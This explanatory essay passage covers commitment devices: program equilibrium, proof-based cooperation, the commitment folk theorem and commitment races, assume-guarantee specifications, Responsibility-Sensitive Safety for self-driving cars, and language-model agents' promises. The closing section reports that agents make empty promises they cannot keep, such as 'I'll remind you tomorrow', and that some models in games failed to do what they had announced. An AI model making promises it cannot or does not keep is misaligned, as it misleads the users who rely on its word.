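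Customers may not benefit from a promise to match prices. Suppose two stores share a market of 100 customers who will each pay up to $500, and the goods cost the stores nothing. If both stores charge $500, each gets half the customers and earns $25,000. A store that cut its price to $450 would normally attract all 100 customers and earn $45,000. But if its competitor matches the cut at once, they split the customers again and each earns $22,500, so neither store has a reason to cut its price. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found such promises make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

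### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies the same idea to computer programs. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other player's program before choosing an action. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Each would rather use the other's space without offering any, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

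Both players could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's program finds a difference and defects, which leaves Column with at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, called a program equilibrium.

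The program avoids the circle because it only compares two files, which doesn't require first working out what the other program will do. It also protects its owner, since it cooperates only with a program that cooperates back, so the owner never gets less than 1. But it is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, so they still need a reason to choose the cooperative program.

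The same method works with more players and other games. Every player submits a program that contains the agreed actions and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If all the programs match, each carries out its part of the agreement. If one differs, the others take the actions that hold its owner to the lowest payoff they can impose.

In practice, two programmers are unlikely to write exactly the same text. If one adds a blank line or names a variable differently, the programs defect against each other even though they would otherwise behave identically. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile for this kind of reason.

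### Programs that predict each other

A program could instead run the other player's program and copy its action. Two such programs would never finish, because Row's would run Column's, which would run Row's, and so on. Oesterheld breaks the loop with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its action.

Suppose Row and Column each submit a program that cooperates immediately with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its action. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, calls this program the ε-grounded Fair Bot. Each run makes its own random draw, and after 20 draws on average, one run cooperates immediately. Each earlier run copies that action in turn, so both players always end up cooperating.

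It is also a best reply to itself. Suppose Column submits a different program, which cooperates with probability q against Row's. Row's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, and Column's average payoff works out at

1.2 + 2.75q − 0.95q²

Column's average payoff rises from 1.2 when it always defects to 3 when it always cooperates. The payoff depends only on how often Column's program cooperates, not on how the program is written. Row takes a small risk in return, because against a program that always defects it averages 0.95, slightly below its security level of 1.

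Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, except that here the "last move" comes from a simulation. His program also cooperates with one that always cooperates, which gives its owner 3 when it could have had 5. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, covers ways to avoid this. Avoiding it may not be desirable, because the owner's gain would come at the other player's expense.

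With three players, the simulations may never end. If each program cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise runs both other programs, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process has about a 95% chance of never ending. One way to stop it is to give all the programs the same random numbers, so that all the runs at a certain depth cooperate at once. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that with shared random numbers, programs that run each other can support a wide range of agreements. Without them, such programs can't support everything Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.

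An agent can also try to prove what its opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
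2. If there is a proof of P, each program will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
3. The proof system can check this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
5. So there is a proof of P. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The two texts don't have to be the same. An opponent can't exploit such a program as long as the proof system never proves anything false. The argument assumes the programs can search for as long as they need, and according to a note added to the paper in 2021, versions for programs with limited resources had yet to be proved. Cooper and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do. Running the network is easier,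 if its owner allows it.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues ask how much players can achieve with conditional commitments of any kind, including programs, contracts and instructions to a lawyer, which they call "commitment devices". Each player chooses a device, which determines that player's action based on the device the other player chose.

One example is a divorce with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and if both spouses do it, their lawyers cooperate.

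Their theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of actions. If a probability distribution over the outcomes gives each player an average payoff of at least its security level, then some equilibrium in commitment devices achieves those payoffs. A single collection of devices is enough to reach all such payoffs.

The security level is the floor because a player can always refuse to commit and guarantee itself that much. The floor is no higher because the other player can hold the player to that level as punishment. When players can randomise, the lowest payoff one player can impose on another equals the highest the other can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the floor is 1. With more than two players, the theorem still holds if the others can coordinate their punishment.

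The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Each device can respond to the device the other player chose.
- The devices are binding, so a player can't change its mind after seeing the result.
- Committing is voluntary. A player who doesn't commit can choose any action, and the other player's device can't find out which one in advance.
- Both players know the game and its payoffs.

A harder game shows how this works. Two players want the same thing, and each can fight for it or give it up.

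| | 2 fights | 2 gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **1 gives up** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee 2 by fighting, and no single outcome gives both of them more. If they tossed a coin to decide which of them fights, each would get 5 on average. If they instead randomised separately, with the same probability of fighting, the most each could average is 3⅛, by fighting with probability ⅝. Kalai and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's result covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately.

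The devices can toss the coin without a third party. Each player submits a plan, a secret number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, the plan might be that player 1 fights and player 2 gives up if the result is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, so the result is 0.3 and player 1 gets 10.

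If player 2's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so is the result, and player 1 can't bias the draw by choosing a particular number. If a player submits a different plan, both fall back on fighting and get 2. Each player therefore prefers to keep to the plan, which gives an expected payoff of 5. But the loser of the draw will get 0 and would then prefer to fight, so the device has to be binding after the draw as well as before it.

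The numbers also have to stay secret until both players have chosen. For a simple coin toss, Kalai and colleagues suggest that each player could publish a large number, the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell in practice which it is, but the player who made the number can prove it later by revealing the factors. The outcome depends on whether both players used the same number of primes.

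### When players have private information

If players know things that others don't, the choice of a device can also pass on information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places and takes two people to dig up. Ann lives at the first place and Ben at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They can't talk, and each must choose one place to go. Their best strategy is to stay home if the treasure is there and otherwise go to the other's home. This works unless the treasure is at the third place, so they find it two-thirds of the time.

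Suppose each person has two devices. The stubborn device always stays at home. The flexible one goes to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each person chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet where the treasure is.

Ann and Ben both want to find the treasure, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. In other games, a player might gain by misleading others. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the earlier result to players with private information, but only to agreements in which no player gains by misrepresenting what it knows and each expects at least as much as it could secure given that knowledge. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal a player's private information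 only if the other player's device meets a condition. Under certain conditions, the players can then reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

### Too many agreements, and the race to commit

The folk theorem permits a very large number of agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could always cooperate and get 3 each. They could also agree that both cooperate a third of the time and Row alone defects the rest. Row would then average about 4.33 and Column 1, which is no worse for Column than having no agreement.

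Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stack of possible contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, which is unlikely unless they talk first. If they can talk, they will probably sign the same one, since both gain from a sale. But each prefers a different contract, so talking may not settle which one they sign.

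An agent that commits first may be able to set the terms of the agreement alone. Suppose Row publishes a program that will join only an agreement in which Row averages 4.2 and Column 1.2, and will otherwise defect. If Column reads this before committing to anything, its best reply is to accept, because 1.2 is more than the 1 it would get otherwise. If Column publishes a similar demand first, Column gets the 4.2. If both publish their demands at the same time, neither accepts the other's terms and both get 1.

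Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, calls this problem "commitment races". Each agent wants to commit before the others do, perhaps before it has thought about what the others want or whether its demand makes sense. Row's demand works only if Column knows about it, so Column may benefit from committing without reading Row's program, which would defeat the purpose of having programs that read each other.

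Column could discourage such demands by committing in advance to accept them only some of the time. If it accepts Row's terms with probability 0.6 and otherwise defects, Row expects 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.92 from making the demand, which is less than the 3 it would get from an equal agreement. But Row has to learn of this policy before it commits, so Column still has to commit first. If Row makes the demand anyway, there is a 40% chance that both get only 1. The two also need to share some idea of what a reasonable agreement is, or each may treat the other's honest offer as a demand to resist.

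In the models by Tennenholtz and by Kalai and colleagues, everybody commits at once, so there is no race to commit first. In practice, somebody has to collect the commitments and keep them hidden until the last one arrives. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, expect agents to compete for the advantage of moving first. An agent could attack the network so that the others' commitments don't get through.

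### Conditional pledges in large groups

Large groups face a further difficulty, because one member's refusal may make the whole agreement fail. Matsushima (2022), in *Free-Rider Problem and Commitment*, considers problems like climate change, in which each agent chooses a level of effort from 0 to 1. Each unit of effort costs the agent c and gives every agent, including itself, a benefit of 1. If c is more than 1 but less than the number of agents, each agent acting alone prefers to make no effort, but all would gain if everyone made more.

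In the simplest scheme he discusses, each country declares the most it is willing to do, and a committee then has every country promise the lowest figure declared. With ten countries and c = 4, each gets 10 − 4 = 6 if all declare 1. If one country declares 0.5 instead, it halves everybody's effort, including its own, and its payoff falls to 3. No country can gain by declaring less than 1, and none ever has to do more than it declared. But if one country declares 0, the other nine also do nothing.

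A gentler rule would reduce the others' promises only enough to remove the gain from dropping out. A country that drops out saves 4 in costs and loses 1 in benefits from its own effort, for a net gain of 3. The other nine therefore have to cut their combined effort by 3, or a third each. Repeating the calculation gives the following promises:

| Countries that do nothing | What each of the others promises |
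|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.24 |

After three countries drop out, the remaining seven do less than a quarter of what they were willing to do. In a larger group, the first few refusals reduce the others' promises much less. With 1,000 agents, one refusal lowers those promises by only 0.3%, but 100 refusals lower them by about 27%.

Matsushima proves that in a large enough group, no rule can both keep promises very close to what the agents declared and keep all the remaining agents willing to cooperate fully. He proposes a "stepwise" rule that keeps almost all of them willing. It sorts cases into categories by how many agents hold back, and cuts the promises further from one category to the next. He also has to assume that agents choose the most cooperative option when several are equally good for them.

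### Who enforces the condition

Matsushima's scheme works only if the agents keep the promises the committee gives them. He accepts that strangers around the world don't trust each other much, and suggests relying on trust within local communities, connected in a hierarchy with the committee at the top. The other arrangements also assume some kind of enforcement.

| Arrangement | What somebody has to ensure |
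|---|---|
| Side payments | that the payments go through, which requires knowing what each player did |
| Programs that read each other | that each program is the one the other player's program read, and that its owner carries out the result |
| Price advertisements | that each advertisement fixes a price, and that the store sells at that price |
| Lawyers and other agents | that the client can't change the instructions later |
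| Pledges set by a committee | that each agent does what the committee assigned it |

The programs may still need enforcement even though a computer runs them. Tennenholtz notes that the computer doesn't necessarily have the authority to carry out their choices. It may determine that both programmers will share their disk space, but if a programmer can still unplug the disk, the program's choice is only a promise.

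In a simulation, the software can move rewards between agents automatically, so enforcing a contract requires no extra resources. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents learned to coordinate through contracts in a wide range of games. But they report that one agent can learn to propose contracts that give it almost all of the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Row could offer a contract under which both cooperate and Column pays Row 1.9. Row would end up with 4.9 and Column with 1.1, only 0.1 more than Column would get without the contract. If Column is self-interested and can only accept or refuse, it will accept.

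Outside simulations, the usual candidates for automatic enforcement are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Many computers keep the blockchain's record jointly, so no single party can change a contract's terms. Sun and colleagues, several of whom worked at organisations that develop or invest in blockchains, think such systems are a good place to test how AI agents cooperate, but they also describe how the systems can go wrong.

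Someone still has to decide the order in which the commitments take effect, and can often read them first. Suppose a trader's program will buy ten tokens at up to €110 each, and the current price is €100. Whoever orders the transactions can buy the tokens at €100 and sell them to the trader at €110, for a profit of €100. The trader's program did what it promised, but it was easy to exploit because it was readable and binding. Hiding the commitments until they take effect would prevent this, but then other programs couldn't respond to them.

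The same problem arises if agents have to prove which program they are running. A company that doesn't want to reveal its model to a competitor might ask a mediator to confirm what the model is. Sun and colleagues point out that the mediator could then take a bribe to lie, and no single agent would have the evidence to prove it, much as a bidder can't hear the auctioneer's other telephone calls.

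Cryptography can replace the mediator with a proof that a certain program produced a certain result. In 2023, this worked for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network. Most systems in use therefore checked for breaches afterwards and penalised them. Such a penalty, like a deposit, has to be larger than the gain from a breach. A penalty that deters ordinary breaches won't be enough to deter an occasional one that is worth far more. Sun and colleagues cite incidents in which attackers exploited such an imbalance and caused losses of $20 million.

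## Building a system guarantee from local promises

A component of a computer system has no interests of its own, so it needs no reward or punishment to keep a promise. The system's designers must give each component a promise it can keep and show that these promises together give the whole system the property they want.

### Specifications that no component can meet

A specification describes what a component is supposed to do. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, 1989) treats it as the set of all courses of events that count as correct. A specification is consistent if it contains at least one course of events. It is realizable if the component can ensure that events take a correct course whatever its environment does, where the environment is everything the component deals with, including users and other components.

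Suppose a component outputs 0 or 1 at every step, and its environment then sends it a 0 or a 1. The specification requires each output to equal the next input. The specification is consistent, because the outputs and the inputs that follow them could both be 0, 1, 1. But the component has to choose first, and the environment can always send the opposite, so the component cannot guarantee that the specification is met.

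Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia, in *Synthesis with Clairvoyance*, use an example of this kind to distinguish three conditions. A specification is satisfiable if some combination of inputs and outputs meets it. It is universally satisfiable if, for every sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs meets it. It is realizable if the component has a strategy that meets the specification using only the inputs received so far.

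| | "The input is always 1" | "Each output equals the next input" | "Each output repeats the last input" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfiable** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Universally satisfiable** | no | yes | yes |
| **Realizable** | no | no | yes |

The middle specification is universally satisfiable because someone who knew all the inputs in advance could write down matching outputs. Player 1 in matching pennies was in the same position, since they had a winning reply to either face but couldn't see the coin. A component that could see each input before it had to produce the matching output could copy it. Kupferman and colleagues point out that components often have this look-ahead in practice, for example when the environment stores its actions in a buffer.

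Knowing how the environment works doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the designer has read the environment's program and knows that it always sends the opposite of the last output. Every output is still wrong. Abadi and colleagues prove that, for any ordinary specification, if no component can meet it in an unpredictable environment, then no component can meet it in some fully predictable environment either. Their proof treats the specification as an endless game between the component and the environment, in which one of the two always has a winning strategy. They know of some exceptions, but these seem artificial.

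If a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a strategy that can defeat any component, and a designer can learn from that strategy what went wrong. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) applies this idea to shields, which are programs that check another program's outputs and correct the unsafe ones. If no shield can meet its specification, the method looks for a simple environment strategy that shows why.

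A computer can test whether a specification is consistent much faster than whether it is realizable. A designer who skips the slower test may prove that a planned system works and only later discover that nobody can build one of its parts. Abadi and colleagues think the greater danger is that the programmers may build something slightly different, to which the proof doesn't apply, and the finished system may then get stuck in unexpected ways.

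A realizable specification can still be a poor one. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared communication line. The arbiter must eventually grant every request and never grant both clients access at once. An arbiter that ignores the requests and alternates between the clients meets this specification. A designer who wants the line to stay free when nobody has requested it needs to add that to the specification.

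A component can be unable to guarantee even a modest promise. In the basic model of Abadi and colleagues, "this register will eventually contain 1" is unrealizable because the environment could keep acting and never give the component a turn. The component can only promise that, if it gets a turn, the register will contain 1.

### Promises that assume something about the others

Engineers call a promise of this form an assume–guarantee specification. The component guarantees M as long as its environment satisfies an assumption E. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with side payments, a player used a conditional promise to give the other a reason to cooperate. A component's condition instead specifies what the component needs to work.

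Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, argue that no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. A circuit designed for voltage levels of 0 and 1 may produce nonsense when an input line is at ½. Their main example is a queue, which receives values from one neighbour and passes them to another in the same order. The sender signals that a value is ready, then waits for the queue to acknowledge it. If a neighbour changes a signal at the wrong moment, real hardware can behave unpredictably. A promise to handle every value correctly whatever the neighbours do would be difficult or impossible to keep, so the designer promises this only while the neighbours follow the protocol. *A Logical View of Composition* states that "the system's obligations are void when the environment operates incorrectly".

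Combining such components is difficult. Each component is part of the others' environment, as Abadi and Lamport point out in *Composing Specifications*, so their promises may depend on one another in a circle.

Their simplest example has two components. One sets a variable c, the other sets a variable d, and both variables start at 0. The first component promises that c will stay at 0 as long as d does, and the second promises that d will stay at 0 as long as c does. Two simple programs can keep these promises, one by repeatedly copying d into c and the other by repeatedly copying c into d. Both variables then stay at 0 forever.

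The result doesn't depend on these particular programs. For either variable to leave 0, one component would have to change its variable first, breaking its promise while the other was still keeping its own.

But what if both change at the same moment? Suppose the promises mean only "if d is always 0, then c is always 0" and the reverse. If both variables switch to 1 at step 5, neither component has broken its promise, because the condition of each promise turned out to be false. Abadi and Lamport had used this weaker form in earlier work. They replaced it with the requirement that the guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. For every step n:

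if d₀ = … = dₙ₋₁ = 0, then cₙ = 0

if c₀ = … = cₙ₋₁ = 0, then dₙ = 0

At step 0, nothing has gone wrong yet, so both variables must be 0. They must therefore both be 0 at step 1, and the same argument covers every later step. Together, the two conditional promises guarantee unconditionally that both variables are always 0.

The first component could instead promise that c will eventually be 1 if d eventually is, and the second that d will eventually be 1 if c eventually is. The same two copying programs keep these promises too. But both variables start at 0 and each program waits for the other, so neither variable ever becomes 1.

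The argument about who breaks a promise first no longer works, because neither component breaks its promise at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant". Similarly, if Ann and Ben each promise to repair the other's roof eventually, provided the other eventually does the same, both can wait forever without breaking their word.

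### Safety and liveness

"c is always 0" is a safety property because any violation happens at a particular instant. "c is eventually 1" is a liveness property because it requires c to become 1 sooner or later. However long c has been 0, it could still become 1 at the next step. For the arbiter, "never grant both clients access at once" is a safety property and "eventually grant every request" is a liveness property. Abadi and Lamport find assume–guarantee promises easiest to combine when the assumptions are safety properties.

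A deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property. If a component promises that c will be 1 by step 10, anybody can tell at step 10 whether it has failed. Suppose both components promise to reach 1 by step 10 as long as the other doesn't miss its deadline, and each guarantee must hold for one step longer than its assumption. Neither has missed a deadline at step 9, so each must be at 1 by step 10, even if the other is still at 0. These promises combine soundly, but the copying programs no longer keep them, because a component that waits for the other will miss its own deadline.

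If Ann and Ben both promise on these terms to finish by 31 August, each has to start without waiting for the other. If Ben doesn't want to take that risk, they can agree on an order. Ann promises to repair Ben's roof by the end of June, and Ben promises to repair hers by the end of August if she has done so. Someone still has to promise to act without waiting for anyone else.

Assumptions about other components can save a designer a lot of work. Another of Abadi and Lamport's examples is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and another subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. If a starts at 12 and b at 18, b drops to 6, then a drops to 6, which is the answer.

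Suppose the first process can't read b and change a in a single step, so it copies b first and then subtracts the copy from a. If b changed in between, the process would subtract an out-of-date number. It therefore has to assume that b doesn't change while a is larger. The second process meets this assumption because it changes b only when b is larger. Likewise, the second process assumes that a doesn't change while b is larger, and the first meets that assumption. Each programmer can therefore check one process using a single assumption about the other, without studying the other's code. In a larger system, the assumption may be far simpler than the program it describes.

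The theorem that justifies this method has further conditions, without which circular reasoning could "prove" anything. If both processes made assumptions that nothing could satisfy, each would keep its promise trivially, and the designer would learn nothing about what they do together.

### Searching for the local promises automatically

So far the designers have chosen the local promises themselves. They might prefer to specify the property they want for the whole system and have a computer work out a program for each component. *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) studies this problem for a fixed set of components with fixed connections. Together, the programs must satisfy the specification for every possible input from the environment.

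They proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such programs exist. They also identified a restricted class of hierarchical arrangements for which an algorithm exists, but its running time can grow faster than 2^n, 2^(2^n), or any expression formed by repeating this step a fixed number of times.

The problem is decidable for a single component, though solving it can take a very long time. With two components, it becomes undecidable if each receives information from the environment that the other doesn't. Finkbeiner and Schewe showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that the problem is decidable exactly when the arrangement of components has no information fork. An arrangement has an information fork if two components, whose programs are both still to be found, can each learn something from the environment that the other can't fully work out.

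A pipeline has no such fork, because the first component receives everything from the environment and each later one receives only what the one before it passes on. A component near the front can therefore predict what the later ones will do, and an algorithm can find the programs one at a time, starting with the best-informed component. A ring that carries messages in both directions is harder if it has five components, because the environment can send one message each way around it, so that two components in the middle each have information the other lacks. This can't happen in a ring of four.

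A designer can remove a fork either by letting one component see what the other receives or by fixing one component's program in advance, so that the algorithm only has to find the remaining programs. Fixing one program may therefore make an unsolvable problem solvable.

The theorem doesn't rule out success in particular cases. A computer can search through small programs and may find some that work, but if none exist, the search may never end. According to Finkbeiner, engineers have used automatic methods to build an arbiter for a widely used type of chip connection and to produce device drivers. If the programs are already written and have finitely many states, a computer can check them by examining their combined behaviour. So engineers can also write the local rules by hand and then prove that together they produce the intended result.

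### A set of rules for every car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such rules for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought test driving alone could never provide enough evidence. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers assumed the public would want self-driving cars to have no more than one per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even over that distance, a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of having none, so a clean record wouldn't distinguish it from a perfect car. The test would also have to start again after any change to the driving software.

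Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. A simulator may accurately predict how people react to one driving program and still mispredict how they react to the next, which might confuse them by doing something odd.

Since no car can rule out being hit, RSS aims to guarantee only that a car will never cause an accident. It starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others, and from five familiar rules:

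1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others aren't giving it to you.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

These promises are vague because people can disagree about what counts as reckless, so the model replaces them with formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the formulas to match human judgement about fault, to let a computer check that a car follows them, and to let the car drive normally. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust their speed would be very careful, but it would hold everyone up in heavy traffic.

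### How far behind to drive

The formula for following another car, introduced earlier with Hasuo's sample values, comes from a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, and the rear car responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the model allows. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that second. It then brakes at no less than 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

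1. During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 metres and speeds up to 22 m/s.
2. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b). The rear car therefore needs another 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres.
3. The front car stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The gap at the start has to cover the difference, which is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Because the front car brakes harder than the rear car, we only need to compare where the two cars stop. If the front car starts out faster, the gap grows until their speeds are equal. After that the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or once both have stopped.

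The result depends heavily on the chosen values. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| The response time is 0.5 seconds | 40.4 m |
| The rear car doesn't accelerate while responding | 45.0 m |
| The rear car promises to brake at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
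| The front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

A gap of 56.5 metres takes 2.8 seconds to cover at this speed. If all cars are 5 metres long and keep this gap, a lane can carry about 1,170 cars an hour. If each driver had to allow for the car in front stopping instantly, the figure would drop to about 830.

### From two cars to a whole road

A gap can become too small even if the rear car does nothing wrong, for example because the front car brakes. RSS therefore also defines a proper response. During the response time, which starts when the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by no more than the permitted amount. It must then brake at the promised rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it may not start again while the gap is unsafe. The front car may not brake harder than the agreed maximum.

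Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the rear car then never hits the front car. The gap is safe when the rear car first sets off, and it must become unsafe before a collision can happen. Once the gap is unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. In both cases, the rear car next drives on from a safe gap, so the same argument applies again.

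A car on a real road has to keep its promises to several neighbours at once. The agent with three switches could keep any two of its promises but not all three. RSS avoids such conflicts on a straight road because each car ahead only sets an upper limit on how fast the car behind may accelerate. The car calculates each limit separately and obeys the lowest. The paper also considers a rule that would require a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, but a car might then have to both accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car in front.

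The model also defines a safe sideways distance for cars in different lanes. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, and the direction that became unsafe last determines how they have to respond. Suppose a car in the next lane is only slightly ahead of yours and begins to move across. The distance along the road was already unsafe, so the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and the other car has to stop moving sideways. If it cuts in anyway and you run into the back of it, the other driver is responsible under the model, although you would be at fault under a simple rule about rear-end collisions. An investigator with an accurate record of both cars' movements could determine afterwards who was responsible.

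The main result is that no collisions will occur if all cars on a multi-lane road always respond properly. The paper calls this "utopia". The proof covers lanes that all follow the same course, and the paper then adds definitions for junctions and other places where routes meet.

The cars are in the same position as the two components that promised to stay at 0. Each driver relies on the car in front not to brake too hard, and makes the same promise to the car behind. These promises are safety properties, so if there is a collision, somebody must have broken a rule first. But the absence of collisions is also only a safety property, and cars that never leave the car park satisfy it. The proof doesn't show that anyone will arrive, which is why the researchers listed normal driving as a separate aim.

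### Choosing the assumptions

The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than the agreed maximum. Suppose it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 and stops after 20 metres. If the rear car started 56.5 metres behind and brakes at only 4 m/s², it is still moving at about 6 m/s when it hits the front car. Braking at about 4.4 m/s² would have avoided the collision. The rear car promised to brake at 4 m/s² or more, so it may well brake hard enough to stop in time, but its promise doesn't guarantee that.

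A higher assumed maximum would make such failures rarer but require larger gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because they determine what each driver may expect of the others. The values can differ between people and machines, which usually respond faster, and between dry and icy roads. A car can't always detect whether the road is icy. If the rear car is on a patch of ice where it can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is on dry road, the required gap is 117 metres. IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that developers of such safety models should consider, but it doesn't specify the values.

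The values also affect how politely the car drives. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Local drivers might see a gap that a regulator considers safe as room to cut in.

### What critics can still object to

Passengers care about whether they will be in a crash, and may take little comfort in somebody else being to blame. The fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring your car to get out of the way of a car that is breaking the rules, if it can. The model assumes that the other car will carry on as it is, and the evasive manoeuvre must not break your car's obligations to anyone else. If a car drifts towards you from the right, you might have to brake or move left, but you may not swerve into the path of a third car. When no permitted manoeuvre exists, your car can keep all its promises and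 still be hit.

Proper responses can also conflict where routes merge. A car may have to stay in the middle of one route in response to a car there, and in the middle of the other route in response to a car on that one, but it can't do both. A car on a main road might also treat every vehicle approaching from a side road as a threat from the side, and brake for traffic that is about to stop. To prevent these problems, the paper gives one route priority. A car without priority may still join the main road if the car already on it can stop in time, since otherwise the joining car might never get out in dense traffic.

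The guarantee also covers only the car's decisions, and it assumes that the car knows where the others are and how fast they are moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect each object. If each system misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will miss it in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They estimate that checking this would take data from around 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion. But if the same fog can blind both systems, their failures are not independent, and both will miss dangers together more often than calculated.

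*Algorithmic Ethics* makes the more technical objection that Mobileye's proposal describes the cars' motion with equations but doesn't state its rules in a formal logic, so a computer can't derive what follows from them. *Algorithmic Ethics* instead expresses the rules as obligations and permissions, and leaves out the equations of motion so that its conclusions don't depend on them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) keeps the equations. It describes RSS in the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that can handle both a car's decisions and its continuous movement, and proves that there are no collisions in the direction of travel. It then turns the model into a Python program in steps that preserve the proof, so that researchers can run it in a driving simulator and compare the simulated cars with the model. If they find a crash while testing a version that nobody has proved safe, they can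 trace it to a fault in the rules.

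## Promises made by language-model agents

A chatbot that tells a user "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no means of doing anything tomorrow, unlike a car that promises to brake at 4 m/s² and has the brakes to do it.

A language model produces text. To do anything else, it has to call tools, which are programs that its operator (the company or person who deploys it) has connected to it. The agent works in turns, each of which begins when the user sends a message and ends when the agent hands control back, including any tool calls in between. After that, an ordinary chatbot doesn't run until the user writes again.

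The agent controls its words and its tool calls during the current turn. Its control over anything later depends on whether the operator lets it run again without a new message, schedule tasks, keep a memory between conversations, and assign work to people. Operators normally give the model a list of its tools, but *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators almost never tell it whether it will run again.

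### Empty promises

Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the system that runs it can carry it out. A promise passes their feasibility test if at least one sequence of actions open to the agent would achieve what it promised, under the stated condition and in time. A promise can fail the test in three ways:

- **Capability failure:** no tool performs the action. An agent without email says, "I'll email you the summary."
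- **Temporal failure:** the agent won't be running at the promised time, and nothing can start it. This is the usual problem with "I'll remind you tomorrow."
- **Agentive failure:** somebody else has to act, and the agent can't assign them the work. It says, "A colleague will call you back."

In the fishing and dining games, some models did not do what they had announced, though they could have. An empty promise, by contrast, is impossible to keep from the moment the agent makes it, so an operator can look for such promises before customers use the system.

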